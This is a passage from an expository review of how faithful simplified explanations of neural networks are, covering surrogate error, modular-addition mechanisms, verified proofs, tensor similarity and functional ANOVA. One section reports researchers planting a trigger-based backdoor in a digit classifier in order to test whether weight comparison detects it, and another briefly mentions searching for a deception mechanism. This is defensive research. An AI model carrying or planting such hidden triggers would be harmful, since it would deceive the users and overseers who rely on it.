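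In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in language models with up to 8 billion weights. They used sparse autoencoders and transcoders, a variant that predicts a layer's output from its input. These explainers learn directions from one collection of text, but the layer may use different directions on other text.

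Suppose a layer's activity on the new text has two perpendicular coordinates with mean squares of 9 and 1, and the explainer keeps only one direction. If it keeps the first coordinate, it captures 90 percent of the total mean square. If its direction is off by an angle θ, it captures (9cos²θ + sin²θ)/10 of the total, which is 70 percent at 30 degrees and 10 percent at 90 degrees. Lim and colleagues prove bounds for any number of directions, in which the extra error grows with the square of the distance between the explainer's directions and the ones the model uses.

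They also propose a repair that rotates the explainer's directions towards those in about 2,000 samples of the layer's activity on the new text and then refits them. In one test, they gave GPT-2, a small language model, prompts designed to elicit false statements and replaced a layer's output with the explainer's approximation. This changed the model's prediction loss by 0.047 without the repair and by 0.0014 with it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model tested, the repair reduced the change only from 0.065 to 0.060.

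The rotation alone aligned the directions perfectly but lowered another measure of faithfulness on GPT-2 from 0.74 to 0.44, so misalignment is only part of the problem. The repair also requires a sample of the new inputs, which analysts won't have if they didn't foresee the change.

Hidden errors matter when people use a simplified model to decide whether the original is safe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, considers a case in which researchers search the simplified model for a mechanism for deception and find none. That result would guarantee little about the original model.

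### Groups that the explanation fits badly

An average can also hide poor fidelity for a whole group of people. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fitted additive models and small decision trees to classifiers trained on four data sets. The classifiers predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a law student passes the bar exam, whether a patient dies in intensive care, and whether a defendant reoffends. The team grouped people by either sex or race, and none of the models received that attribute as an input.

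The team compared each surrogate's overall agreement with the classifier to its agreement in the group where they agreed least. The gap ranged from 0 to 13.5 percentage points. The table gives the results for surrogates of neural networks.

| Data set | Groups | Gap for additive surrogate | Gap for tree surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Sex (2) | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Bar exam | Race (5) | 13.5 | 11.5 |
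| Intensive care | Sex (2) | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | Race (2) | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The additive surrogate with the 13.5-point gap looked good overall. When the network predicted that one student would pass and another would fail, the surrogate ranked the two in the right order 93.2 percent of the time. This problem can be serious, but it is far from universal, since most of the other gaps were small.

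An average score hides a group's low agreement most easily when the group is small. If a group makes up 5 percent of the data and its agreement is 13.5 points below average, agreement on the other 95 percent needs to be only 0.7 points above average to offset it.

Poor fidelity for one group can also make a network look fairer than it is. Suppose a network approves 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another, while its surrogate approves 52 and 48 percent. The approval gap is 20 points for the network but only 4 for the surrogate. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the two gaps differ by the difference between the surrogate's average errors in the two groups, which here are −8 and +8 points.

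The team tried giving each group equal weight when fitting surrogate decision trees by repeating examples from the smaller groups. This didn't reduce the gaps consistently and made one of them substantially larger. Making the network fairer had mixed results. On the bar exam data, it reduced the average difference between groups in the tree's agreement with the network from 7.4 to 0.8 points. But the difference in how well the tree reproduced the network's ranking was 5.8 points before and 7.0 after.

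Analysts can at least report fidelity separately for each group, although small groups provide little evidence. The bar exam test set had about 2,000 students, so a group making up 5 percent of it would have about 100. Even if the surrogate matched the network for all 100, the 3/n bound would rule out only failure rates above about 3 percent in that group.

### When a known error is acceptable

Rudin argues that errors like these are a reason not to rely on surrogates at all. A surrogate that differs from the network must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the network 90 percent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the reader can't tell which. Rudin concludes that the reader can't trust the explanation, and so can't trust the network either.

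This argument is strong when the reader knows only an average, but much weaker when the reader knows the maximum error and has a specific question. For example, the square-root product that approximated min(x, y) was never off by more than 1/9. If the reader wants to know whether the network's output is above 1/2, the answer is yes wherever the product is above 11/18 and no wherever it is below 7/18. This settles the question for 75 percent of inputs, and the reader can run the network on the rest. Every answer obtained this way is correct, even though the product almost never equals the network's output exactly.

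Comparisons between inputs work similarly. If the maximum error is ε and the explanation gives one applicant a score more than 2ε above another's, the network also ranks the first applicant higher. For smaller differences, the network may rank them either way. Li and colleagues point out that well-understood instruments come with engineering tolerances that specify where they may fail, and would like AI models to have them too.

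An average fidelity score can be enough for some purposes. If a surrogate and a network agree on 90 percent of loan applicants, their overall approval rates can differ by at most ten percentage points, which may be acceptable to an auditor who wants a rough estimate. The average is not enough to tell a particular applicant why the network refused a loan, or to compare approval rates between groups without knowing the fidelity in each group.

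Rudin focuses mainly on decisions about individuals, such as bail and parole, where an average gives no assurance about any single case. She also argues that a readable model can often replace the original. COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that a three-rule model based on age and past crimes is equally accurate. When such a model exists, there is little reason to accept any error in an explanation of the more complicated one. A surrogate with a known error is easier to justify when no readable model performs as well as the network.

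To limit how much a surrogate relies on the wrong inputs, a bound on its error also has to cover combinations of input values that never occur in the data. Lakkaraju and Bastani, in *How do I fool you?* (2019), warn that when inputs are correlated, even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can use entirely different inputs from the model. The surrogate in Rudin's re-arrest example, which uses race to imitate a model that ignores it, could therefore have a tiny maximum error on the people in the data. But suppose the error is at most ε for every combination of input values. Changing only a person's race leaves the model's output unchanged, so it can change the surrogate's output by at most 2ε. Tests on typical people can't establish such a bound.

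## Explanations checked on every input

If a network has few possible inputs, an analyst can get a bound that holds for all of them by trying each one. Otherwise, the analyst has to derive the bound from the weights. Researchers have done both, mostly for small networks trained on problems from arithmetic and algebra.

### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113. The network receives the numbers a and b and scores every candidate answer c. Running it on all 12,769 pairs therefore gives its complete table of outputs, which has 113³, or 1,442,897, entries.

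The scores turned out to be close to a sum of five cosines:

f(a, b, c) ≈ α1·cos(w1(a + b − c)) + … + α5·cos(w5(a + b − c))

Each w is 2πk/113 for a whole number k, and this network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When c is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1. A single cosine would rank the right answer first, but the best wrong answer would score 0.998. With five equal coefficients, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6.

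The cosine of a sum of three inputs needs at most three real product terms, even if one input is negated, so fifteen products are enough for the formula's five cosines. Written as cosines, the formula is shorter still, with five frequencies and five coefficients in place of about 226,000 weights.

An additive explanation would fail completely here, even if it included every pairwise term. Each cosine averages to zero over all values of any one of a, b or c, so the formula, like parity, is a pure three-way interaction.

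### Testing the five cosines

Nanda and colleagues fitted the five coefficients by least squares, and the formula explained 95 percent of the variance in the table. This figure has no sampling error because it covers every entry. But it is an average, and the formula's values typically differ from the entries by about 22 percent of the scores' standard deviation.

The formula is better at addition than the network, as measured by the loss, which is near zero when almost all the probability is on the right answer. The network's loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, and replacing its scores with the formula's reduced the loss to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The 5 percent of the variance that the formula misses is therefore part of what the network computes, but it doesn't help the network add.

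The team examined the network's weights and activity to check whether it uses these cosines. The weights that turn the 512 hidden neurons into scores have a rank of approximately 10, with one direction for the sine and one for the cosine of each frequency. Along these directions, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explains 93 to 98 percent of the variance in the neurons' activity.

The team also removed parts of the computation and measured how the loss changed, a method called ablation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while deleting every frequency except those five lowered it by 70 percent. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activity raised the loss to 5.27, worse than random guessing (4.73). These experiments are much stronger evidence about the mechanism than the 95 percent figure, because they test which parts of the network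 the answers depend on.

The formula also helped explain a sudden improvement during training. The network was trained on only 30 percent of the pairs, and it memorized them long before it could add any others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs then rose abruptly after about 10,000 passes through the data, a pattern called grokking. Nanda and colleagues tested earlier versions of the network using only the five frequencies, and found that this "restricted loss" began to fall well before accuracy on unseen pairs improved. They also deleted those frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs, which rose between about pass 1,400 and pass 9,400. So the network was gradually switching from memorization to the cosines while its test scores barely changed.

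Such measures are hard to use during training because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, researchers typically derive them from the finished network and only then apply them to earlier versions. Nobody could have computed this restricted loss at that stage without already knowing the five frequencies.

### Similar outputs from a different mechanism

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found a second method. Both methods begin by placing each number on a circle, at angle wa for a and wb for b. In the "clock" method, the network multiplies sines and cosines to add the two angles, while in the "pizza" method it averages the two points. The midpoint lies at angle w(a + b)/2 or directly opposite, and doubling either angle gives w(a + b).

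The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, and this distance appears as an extra factor in the scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

If a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and all the scores are close to zero. A network can compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, because a pair that is opposite on one circle usually isn't opposite on another. One network of this type got 32.8 percent of sums right with a single circle and 91.4 percent with three.

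The team reduced that network's input representation to one circle, then tested both formulas on all 59³ of its scores. The pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance and the clock formula about 75 percent. The clock formula, though wrong, does fairly well because it differs from the pizza formula only by a factor that never changes sign. Even if a network followed the pizza formula exactly, the best multiple of the clock formula would explain 8/π², or 81 percent, of the variance.

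The outputs are a worse guide to the network's method when all the circles are included. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines why the scores of supposed pizza networks are closer to the clock formula. It finds that these networks also use a circle with twice the frequency, which compensates for pairs that are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues had already described such a circle, which contributes a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b))·cos(w(a + b − c)). Adding 0.42 times this term to the pizza formula changes the range of the extra factor from 0 to 1 to about 0.42 to 0.72. The clock formula would then explain about 99 percent of the variance, although the network still averages points and never multiplies a's coordinates by b's.

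Zhong and colleagues told the two methods apart by measuring how a score responds to small changes in the representations of a and b. Averaging treats a and b alike, so the responses should match, while multiplication generally makes them differ. The similarity of the responses was 0.99 in the pizza network and 0.33 in a clock network. Networks with normal attention tended to learn the clock method, while those with constant or nearly constant attention tended to learn the pizza method.

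Many networks used neither. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly placed the numbers on circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study. The five cosines therefore explain one network and others like it well, but not modular addition by neural networks in general.

### How neurons double an angle

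Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the pizza networks' neurons double the midpoint's angle, but only by trying every input, and had not explained how the neurons do it. Yip and colleagues worked out how max(0, z) neurons can do this.

Let s = w(a + b)/2 be the midpoint's angle. Leaving out the midpoint's distance from the centre, a neuron with phase φ computes max(0, cos(s + φ)) and adds that amount, times cos(wc + 2φ), to the score for c. With many neurons whose phases are spread around the circle, the sum is close to an integral:

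∫ max(0, cos(s + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a + b − c))

To check this, substitute u = s + φ. The second factor becomes cos(2u − w(a + b − c)), which splits into a cos 2u term and a sin 2u term. The sin 2u term integrates to zero by symmetry, and the integral of max(0, cos u)·cos 2u over a full circle is 2/3.

Each neuron thus corresponds to one rectangle in an approximation of the area under a curve. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, each neuron's output phase was almost exactly twice its input phase, as the formula requires.

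We can bound the error of such an approximation from the widths of the rectangles, without running the network. Yip and colleagues write max(0, z) as z/2 + |z|/2 and treat the linear half separately. For the other half, the curve's slope is never more than 2, so a rectangle of width h, with its height taken at the middle, is off by at most h²/2. The average gap between phases was 0.054 for one frequency. If the phases were evenly spaced, the errors would add up to at most 0.17, compared with an average size of about 0.85 for the integral. The real gaps are quite uneven, which loosens the bound, but the team still obtained useful bounds that cover every input. The time to compute them grows linearly with the number of weights.

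### From an explanation to a guarantee

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a general test of explanations. The analyst writes a program that computes a number from the network's weights, then proves that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The analyst may use the explanation to find shortcuts for the program, but even a wrong explanation can't make the program overstate the accuracy.

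The team trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers averaged 99.92 percent accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 17 million) sequences. The explanation is that the network attends about 3.4 times more to a number than to the number one below it, and then copies what it attends to.

The attention scores form a 64-by-64 table, with a row for each possible value of the last number in the sequence and a column for each possible value of the number receiving attention. The table is almost exactly the product of a row factor and a column factor, since its first singular value is about 7,800 and its second is about 13. The row factor is nearly constant, so the score depends almost entirely on the number receiving attention.

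Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, which range from testing every sequence to relying heavily on the explanation. The table shows some of them, with averages over the 151 networks.

| Strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Run only sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Bound the network's parts separately | 70.2% | 2 million |
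| Also approximate the attention table by a low-rank one | 67.5% | 4 million |
| Also approximate the direct path from input to output | 61.0% | 2 million |

The second strategy works because of how attention averages. For the sequence 3, 9, 40, 17, the cases to check are the sequences with the same maximum (40) and last number (17) whose other numbers come from 40, 17 and either 3 or 9, but not both. If the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original. The number of cases therefore grows with 64³ instead of 64⁴.

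The later strategies check fewer cases by treating parts of the network separately, but each shortcut weakens the guarantee, because the proof has to allow for the worst possible value wherever the explanation leaves something out. A guarantee of 67.5 percent for a network that is 99.92 percent accurate therefore means that the explanation, as used in the proof, leaves out a lot. With proofs of the same length, networks whose attention tables were closer to a single product had tighter guarantees, as we'd expect if the bound measures faithfulness. The relationship was loose, though, with an R² of 0.41 in the clearest case.

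A loose bound can also come from clumsy reasoning. Suppose one part of a network contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y is between 0 and 63, so the total is always 0. If we take the worst case of each part separately, we get a lower bound of 0 − 63 = −63. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this looseness by moving the average effect of y from one part into the other before taking the worst cases. Without that step, their guarantee falls from 70.2 percent to 34.9 percent, even though the understanding of the network is essentially the same. So although a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, a loose one may only mean that nobody has found a good proof.

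*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. Trying every input gives the tightest possible bound without any explanation, so an explanation is useful here only if it makes the proof shorter.

### Small errors that add up

The biggest obstacle Gross and colleagues found is noise with no apparent structure. If 100 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 0.1. If we know only their sizes, we have to allow for a total as large as 1.

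Multiplying matrices makes this worse, because each matrix can amplify the errors from the one before. The attention table is a product of four main matrices. Approximating the finished table by a single product works well. But when the team approximated each matrix separately by a single product and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless.

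Multiplying the matrices out would show that the errors cancel, but the proof was meant to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem would be worse in deeper networks than in the single-layer, attention-only ones they studied. They suggest settling for arguments about typical errors instead of worst cases, which would be more practical but would give up the guarantee for every input.

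### A dispute about permutations

Proofs can also help when researchers disagree about a mechanism. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the work on modular addition to other groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone. One example is S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, x and y, and has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing y and then x.

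Chughtai and colleagues claimed that such networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. In 2024, Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network and argued that it uses cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. Both teams had looked inside the networks and found evidence for their accounts.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both had missed. In the simplest case of their formula for S5, each of the five places has a different number, and there is a neuron for each pair of places i and j. The neuron compares the number at the place where y sends object j with the number at the place from which x moves an object to i. If doing y and then x takes j to i, these are the same place, so the difference is zero and the neuron is off. If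 the neuron is on, the combined rearrangement can't take j to i, and the neuron lowers the score of every candidate that does.

Every wrong answer loses points this way, and the right answer loses none. For a given candidate, the five relevant differences add up to zero because the same five numbers appear on both sides. If the candidate is wrong, the differences aren't all zero, so at least one is positive, and the neuron for that pair is on.

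Trained networks follow this scheme only approximately, so Wu and colleagues wrote a program to bound the effect of the deviations. The program builds an idealized network from the explanation and computes the margin by which the right answer's score exceeds the next highest. If every score in the real network differs from its idealized value by less than half that margin, the real network must also be right.

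For 45 percent of the networks trained on S5, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent, and it ran three times faster than trying all 14,400 pairs. Wu and colleagues couldn't use the two earlier explanations to get a useful bound that improved on trying every pair. This is good evidence that the new explanation is more complete for those 45 percent. It doesn't prove the earlier explanations false, since someone else might use them to find a better proof. The dispute is less settled for the other 55 percent, because a weak guarantee could mean a different mechanism, a noisier version of the same one, or a bound that is too crude.

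### Comparing networks by their weights

All of these proofs first needed a detailed explanation of a particular network. Part of the checking can be automatic for networks made of bilinear layers, which multiply weighted sums of the inputs. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) introduces "tensor similarity", a score that compares two such networks without running either.

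One output of a single bilinear layer is the sum of Qij·xi·xj over all pairs i and j, where Q is the layer's symmetric table for that output. A second layer, or a simplified explanation of the first, has its own table P. Multiplying the two outputs f and g gives

f·g = sum over i, j, k, l of Qij · Pkl · xi·xj·xk·xl

Now let the inputs be independent and Gaussian, meaning that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of xi·xj·xk·xl is zero unless the four indices match in pairs, because any input that appears an odd number of times averages to zero. There are three ways to pair them: i with j and k with l, i with k and j with l, or i with l and j with k. Each pairing that matches contributes 1. (If all four indices are equal, all three pairings match, which gives the correct fourth moment of 3.) The average is therefore

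average of f·g = (sum of Qii)·(sum of Pkk) + 2·(sum of Qij·Pij)

Every term on the right comes from the weights. Dividing by the square root of the product of the averages of f² and g² gives a score between −1 and 1, which equals 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other. For a layer with several outputs, we sum the averages over the outputs before dividing.

The score ignores differences in weights that don't affect the function. For example, the one-neuron and two-neuron layers that compute xy have the same table, so they score 1. The first term of the two-neuron version alone, (x + y)²/4, has a similarity of 0.58 to xy. The square of the similarity, here a third, is the share of the mean square of xy that the best multiple of (x + y)²/4 explains.

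This exact figure is still an average over inputs. For a single bilinear layer, the table Q − P also gives a maximum error. For an input vector of length r, the two outputs differ by at most r² times the largest absolute eigenvalue of Q − P, and some input of that length reaches this limit.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare deeper networks one layer at a time, because accounting for every symmetry of the whole network at once would take too much computation. As a result, two deep networks can get a low similarity score even though they compute the same function. For example, one network might compute xy and square it, while another computes x² and y² and multiplies them. Both output x²y², but the layer-by-layer calculation in the paper's appendix gives them a similarity of 0.

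### A backdoor and a forgotten digit

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether the score reveals changes that ordinary tests miss. They trained a one-layer bilinear network to recognize house numbers in photographs, then trained it further to add a backdoor. In 10 percent of the images for this further training, they added a small black diamond in the upper right corner and changed the label to 9. The network then answered 9 for 96 percent of the images with a diamond, while its accuracy on clean test images was 81 percent.

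They compared versions of the network saved before and after the backdoor was added. The table shows how much more similar versions from the same period were than versions from different periods, so a higher number is a clearer sign of the change.

| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all outputs | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
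| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detected the change without any images. Testing on images with the diamond worked better but required knowing the trigger. An analyst who didn't know the target digit could compute the score for each of the ten outputs. But tensor similarity needs a clean version for comparison, and it shows that something changed without identifying the trigger.

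Another experiment tested whether the score can locate a change. The team trained the network on the digits 0 to 4, then added the others one at a time. After a control stage with all ten digits, they removed 9 from the training data and later restored it. The network forgot the digit while it was missing. The similarity score for the output 9 grouped the version that had forgotten the digit with the versions that had never seen it, and separated it from those trained on all ten digits. The control stage shows that further training alone didn't produce the same effect.

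The team also returned to addition modulo 113 and trained a bilinear layer with 64 hidden neurons on 60 percent of the pairs for 100,000 steps. Accuracy on the other pairs again jumped from chance to perfect. The saved versions of the network fell into three groups, corresponding to the random start, memorization and the final solution. But the network's function kept changing after the jump, and its frequencies settled only near the end of training. Tensor similarity showed this without requiring anyone to identify the frequencies first, as the restricted loss does.

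### Inputs that never occur

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that the method's main limitation is its need for a special architecture. Most leading models contain other nonlinear functions, and for these the averages don't reduce to simple sums over the weights. They cite evidence that networks built from multiplications can perform about as well as standard ones, and argue that such networks are useful for research even if companies never adopt them. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

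The choice of Gaussian inputs is a subtler problem. In the addition experiment, a valid input consists of 226 numbers, with a single 1 among the first 113 to indicate a, a single 1 among the rest to indicate b, and zeros everywhere else, and Gaussian inputs almost never look like this. The table Q for one output has 25,651 distinct entries, of which 12,656 multiply the inputs for two different values of a, or two different values of b, which can't both be 1. Almost half of the entries therefore have no effect on the output for any valid input, but they all count towards the score, so two networks could agree on every addition and still have a low similarity.

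Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how much the input distribution matters by training small networks to find the second-largest of four numbers. They compared tensor similarity with the similarity of the networks' outputs on each of nine distributions. The correlation was above 0.9 on eight of them, but 0.61 on the ninth, where the fourth number was always −10. The fourth number was then never the right answer, so many of the weights had little effect on the outputs. The result is encouraging for inputs that use the whole network, but many of the networks learned the task poorly. Accuracy was about 50 percent or less on six of the nine distributions, because a single bilinear layer without constants gives the same output for x and −x.

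Their answer to the objection is that the definition allows other ways of weighting the inputs. For Gaussian inputs with covariance matrix C, for example, the average of f·g becomes

trace(QC)·trace(PC) + 2·trace(QCPC)

where the trace is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. An analyst could estimate C from real data, so that directions in which the data vary little would count for less.

The weighting would then depend on a sample again. If a trigger lies in a direction that barely appears in the sampled data, a score weighted by those data will give it little weight. The standard Gaussian score is more likely to reveal such a trigger because it also covers unexpected inputs, but for the same reason it counts many differences that will never matter.

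## Why equally accurate explanations can disagree

The analyst's choice of inputs affects an explanation's terms as well as its score. Two explanations can match a network equally well on all of those inputs, even though a higher income raises the output in one and lowers it in the other.

Terms can add up exactly to a function even if they are meaningless, as long as one term corrects the errors in the others. *Functional Decomposition*, a textbook chapter, gives a deliberately silly example for a function of three inputs. The curve for the first input is 2x1 plus the number of shoes the reader owns, the other curves and the pairwise terms are zero, and the three-way term makes up the difference, so the sum equals the function exactly.

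Sensible rules can disagree too. The ANOVA rule averages over the other inputs, so both curves for xy are flat when x and y are independent and average zero. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) uses the anchored decomposition, in which an input's curve is the change in output when that input alone moves away from a fixed baseline. If the baseline is x = y = 1, then

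xy = 1 + (x − 1) + (y − 1) + (x − 1)(y − 1)

and both curves rise. Neither version is wrong, so an analyst has to state the rule along with the curves.

The analyst also has to state the input distribution. If the inputs are independent, the ANOVA curve for x in the function xy has a slope equal to the average of y. If y averages 2 among one lender's applicants and −1 among another's, the same network's curve for x rises at the first lender and falls at the second. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) covers the case where the analyst isn't sure which distribution applies and so has several decompositions of one function.

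### When inputs move together

Suppose x1 and x2 are two records of the same income, so x2 always equals x1 in the data. Then the formulas x1 + x2, 2x1, 2x2 and 101x1 − 99x2 agree on all the data. But the first gives the two records equal effects, the second and third depend on only one record each, and the fourth gives the records large opposite effects. Running the network at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 would distinguish the formulas, because they give 1, 2, 0 and 101 there.

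Accurate explanations can disagree even when the inputs are strongly correlated rather than identical. If x1 and x2 each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99, then 3x1 − x2 explains 98 percent of the variance of x1 + x2, even though it gives x2 the wrong sign. If the inputs were independent, the same formula would do far worse than always predicting the average.

Dependence between inputs can also make an interaction look like a curve in a single input. If x always equals y, then xy equals x² on the data, and an additive surrogate fits it perfectly. Tan and colleagues point out that an additive surrogate captures whatever part of an interaction its curves can represent.

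Methods that vary one input alone have a different problem, because they run the network on combinations that never occur. Let x1 and x2 be equal and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the network compute

f = x1 + 10(x1 − x2)²

On the data, the second part is zero and the output rises steadily from 0 to 1. Partial dependence sets x1 to a value z in every row but leaves x2 unchanged, which gives the curve 10z² − 9z + 3.33. The curve falls from 3.33 at z = 0 to 1.31 at z = 0.45, then rises to 4.33 at z = 1. All of it lies above every output the network produces on the data.

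Giles Hooker proposed a remedy in 2007, the generalized functional ANOVA. His concern was that common diagnostics can give too much weight to regions where data hardly ever occur, and machine learning models may extrapolate poorly there. His method splits f into the same kinds of pieces as the ordinary version but chooses them to minimize

∫ (sum of all pieces − f)² · p(x) dx

where p is the density of the data, so combinations that never occur have no influence.

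Many sets of pieces make this integral zero, so Hooker adds a condition called hierarchical orthogonality. This condition requires the product of an interaction and any function of only some of its inputs to average to zero over the data. The interaction between x1 and x2 therefore can't contain anything that a curve in x1 or a curve in x2 could capture.

A simpler idea would be to keep the ordinary formulas but average only over cases that share the given value of an input. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) works this out for a weighted sum of two correlated, normally distributed inputs. If the network computes f = x1 and the correlation is 0.9, the pieces are

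curve for x1: x1

curve for x2: 0.9·x2

interaction: −0.9·x2

The network's output does not depend on x2, but x2 still gets a curve because it helps to predict x1. The interaction term, −0.9·x2, then cancels that curve. Hooker's condition rules out this decomposition because the product of the interaction term and x2 averages −0.9 rather than 0. The only decomposition that meets the condition has x1 as the first curve and zero for every other piece.

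Hierarchical orthogonality is weaker than the orthogonality of the ordinary version. In the three-input case described in *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014), a curve for x1 is orthogonal to any interaction that includes x1, but two curves can be correlated. The variances of the pieces then don't add up to the variance of f. For f = x1 + x2 with a correlation of 0.9, the total variance is 3.8. Each curve contributes 1, and the remaining 1.8 comes from the correlation between the inputs, so it can't be assigned to either one alone.

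Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, give an explicit way to build the pieces. For a pair of inputs between −1 and 1, they use functions of the form

φ(x1) · ψ(x2) / p(x1, x2)

where φ and ψ are polynomials that integrate to zero and p is the joint density of the pair. To average the product of this function and any g(x1) over the data, we multiply by p, which cancels the p in the denominator. What remains is the integral of φ·g times the integral of ψ, and the second factor is zero. Every such function therefore satisfies Hooker's condition, and finding the decomposition becomes a matter of estimating coefficients by least squares. In their experiments, curves and pairwise terms often captured most of the variance in a model's output. They present the estimator only as a proof of concept and leave its convergence to later work.

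The method breaks down where the density p is nearly zero, because dividing by p makes these functions enormous there. Ferrere and colleagues assume that the density stays above some positive constant on the whole box. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) makes the weaker assumption that the joint density is never below a fixed fraction of what it would be if any group of inputs were independent of the rest. Two identical inputs violate both assumptions. In that case, x1 + x2, 2x1 and 2x2 all satisfy Hooker's requirements, and his method gives no reason to prefer one.

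The sum-to-zero rule of Park and colleagues picks a single answer for any function on the whole box, because it averages over each input separately. But that answer then depends on how the network behaves at combinations of inputs that may never occur. Hooker's weighting suits studies of how scores vary among real applicants, while finding a hidden trigger requires knowing how the network behaves at unusual combinations.

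### Data in two separate regions

Products have a similar problem when the data leave part of the box empty. Liu and Hiabu give an example with two inputs where the data lie in only two squares. In one square both inputs are between −1 and 0, and in the other both are between 0 and 1. Suppose the network's output is x1·x2 in both squares. These three products match it perfectly on the data:

| Curve for x1 | Curve for x2 | Product at (−1, 1) | Product at (1, −1) |
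|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2 | −1 | −1 |
| x1 without its sign | x2 without its sign | 1 | 1 |
| x1 without its sign, times 10 if x1 is negative | x2 without its sign, divided by 10 if x2 is negative | 10 | 0.1 |

The first version has rising lines and the second has V-shaped curves. In the third, x1 seems to matter mainly when it is negative and x2 mainly when it is positive. The products differ only in the two empty squares.

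The two inputs are always negative together, so flipping the sign of both curves in that region leaves their product unchanged. The factor of 10 cancels because it multiplies one curve and divides the other, and any other positive number would work as well. More inputs allow more such factors. If two regions have separate ranges for each of 22 inputs, an analyst can choose 21 factors without changing any prediction on the data.

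Liu and Hiabu require every factor to be positive, which rules out the straight lines in the first version. This also makes it safer to combine repeated fits, because positive curves can't cancel when averaged. Without this requirement, one fit could produce the curves x1 and x2 and another could produce −x1 and −x2. Both fits would be perfect, but averaging their curves would give zero everywhere.

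Requiring the curves to be positive doesn't remove the factor of 10, and neither does normalizing them. Liu and Hiabu scale each curve so that its logarithm averages zero over the data. This rules out multiplying the whole x1 curve by 3 and dividing the x2 curve by 3. But in the third version, the scaling multiplies both halves of a curve by the same factor, so the negative half of the x1 curve remains ten times as high as the positive half.

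Since the network is available, the simplest remedy is to run it in the empty squares. An output of −1 at (−1, 1) would favour the straight lines, and an output of 10 the third version. A second query, at (1, −1), tests whether any single product can fit the whole box. For every product, the outputs at these two corners must multiply to the same number as the outputs at the two data corners, which here is 1. If the network gives 2 at both empty corners, the outputs multiply to 4, so no single product fits the whole box.

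These queries describe how the network extrapolates, which may not interest a reader who only cares about real cases. That reader can still use the shape of each curve within a region, because each square contains every combination of its own x1 and x2 values. However, the data can't support comparisons of the curves' heights between regions.

Additive explanations have the same weakness. If we raise the x1 curve by 1 wherever x1 is positive and lower the x2 curve by 1 wherever x2 is positive, the explanation's output on the data stays the same. Hooker's method can't distinguish these versions either, because the density is zero in the empty squares.

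Even when the data fill the input box, a program that minimizes error may find several formulas that fit almost equally well. Liu and Hiabu show one stage of their model where repeated fits produced two distinct sets of curves. They advise against assuming that the factors can be uniquely recovered.

### Large terms that cancel

In the example where the network computes x1 and ignores x2, the terms 0.9·x2 and −0.9·x2 each look important, but together they do nothing. One way to detect this is to compare the sizes of the terms with the size of their sum:

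cancellation ratio = (size of term 1 + … + size of term R) / (size of the sum)

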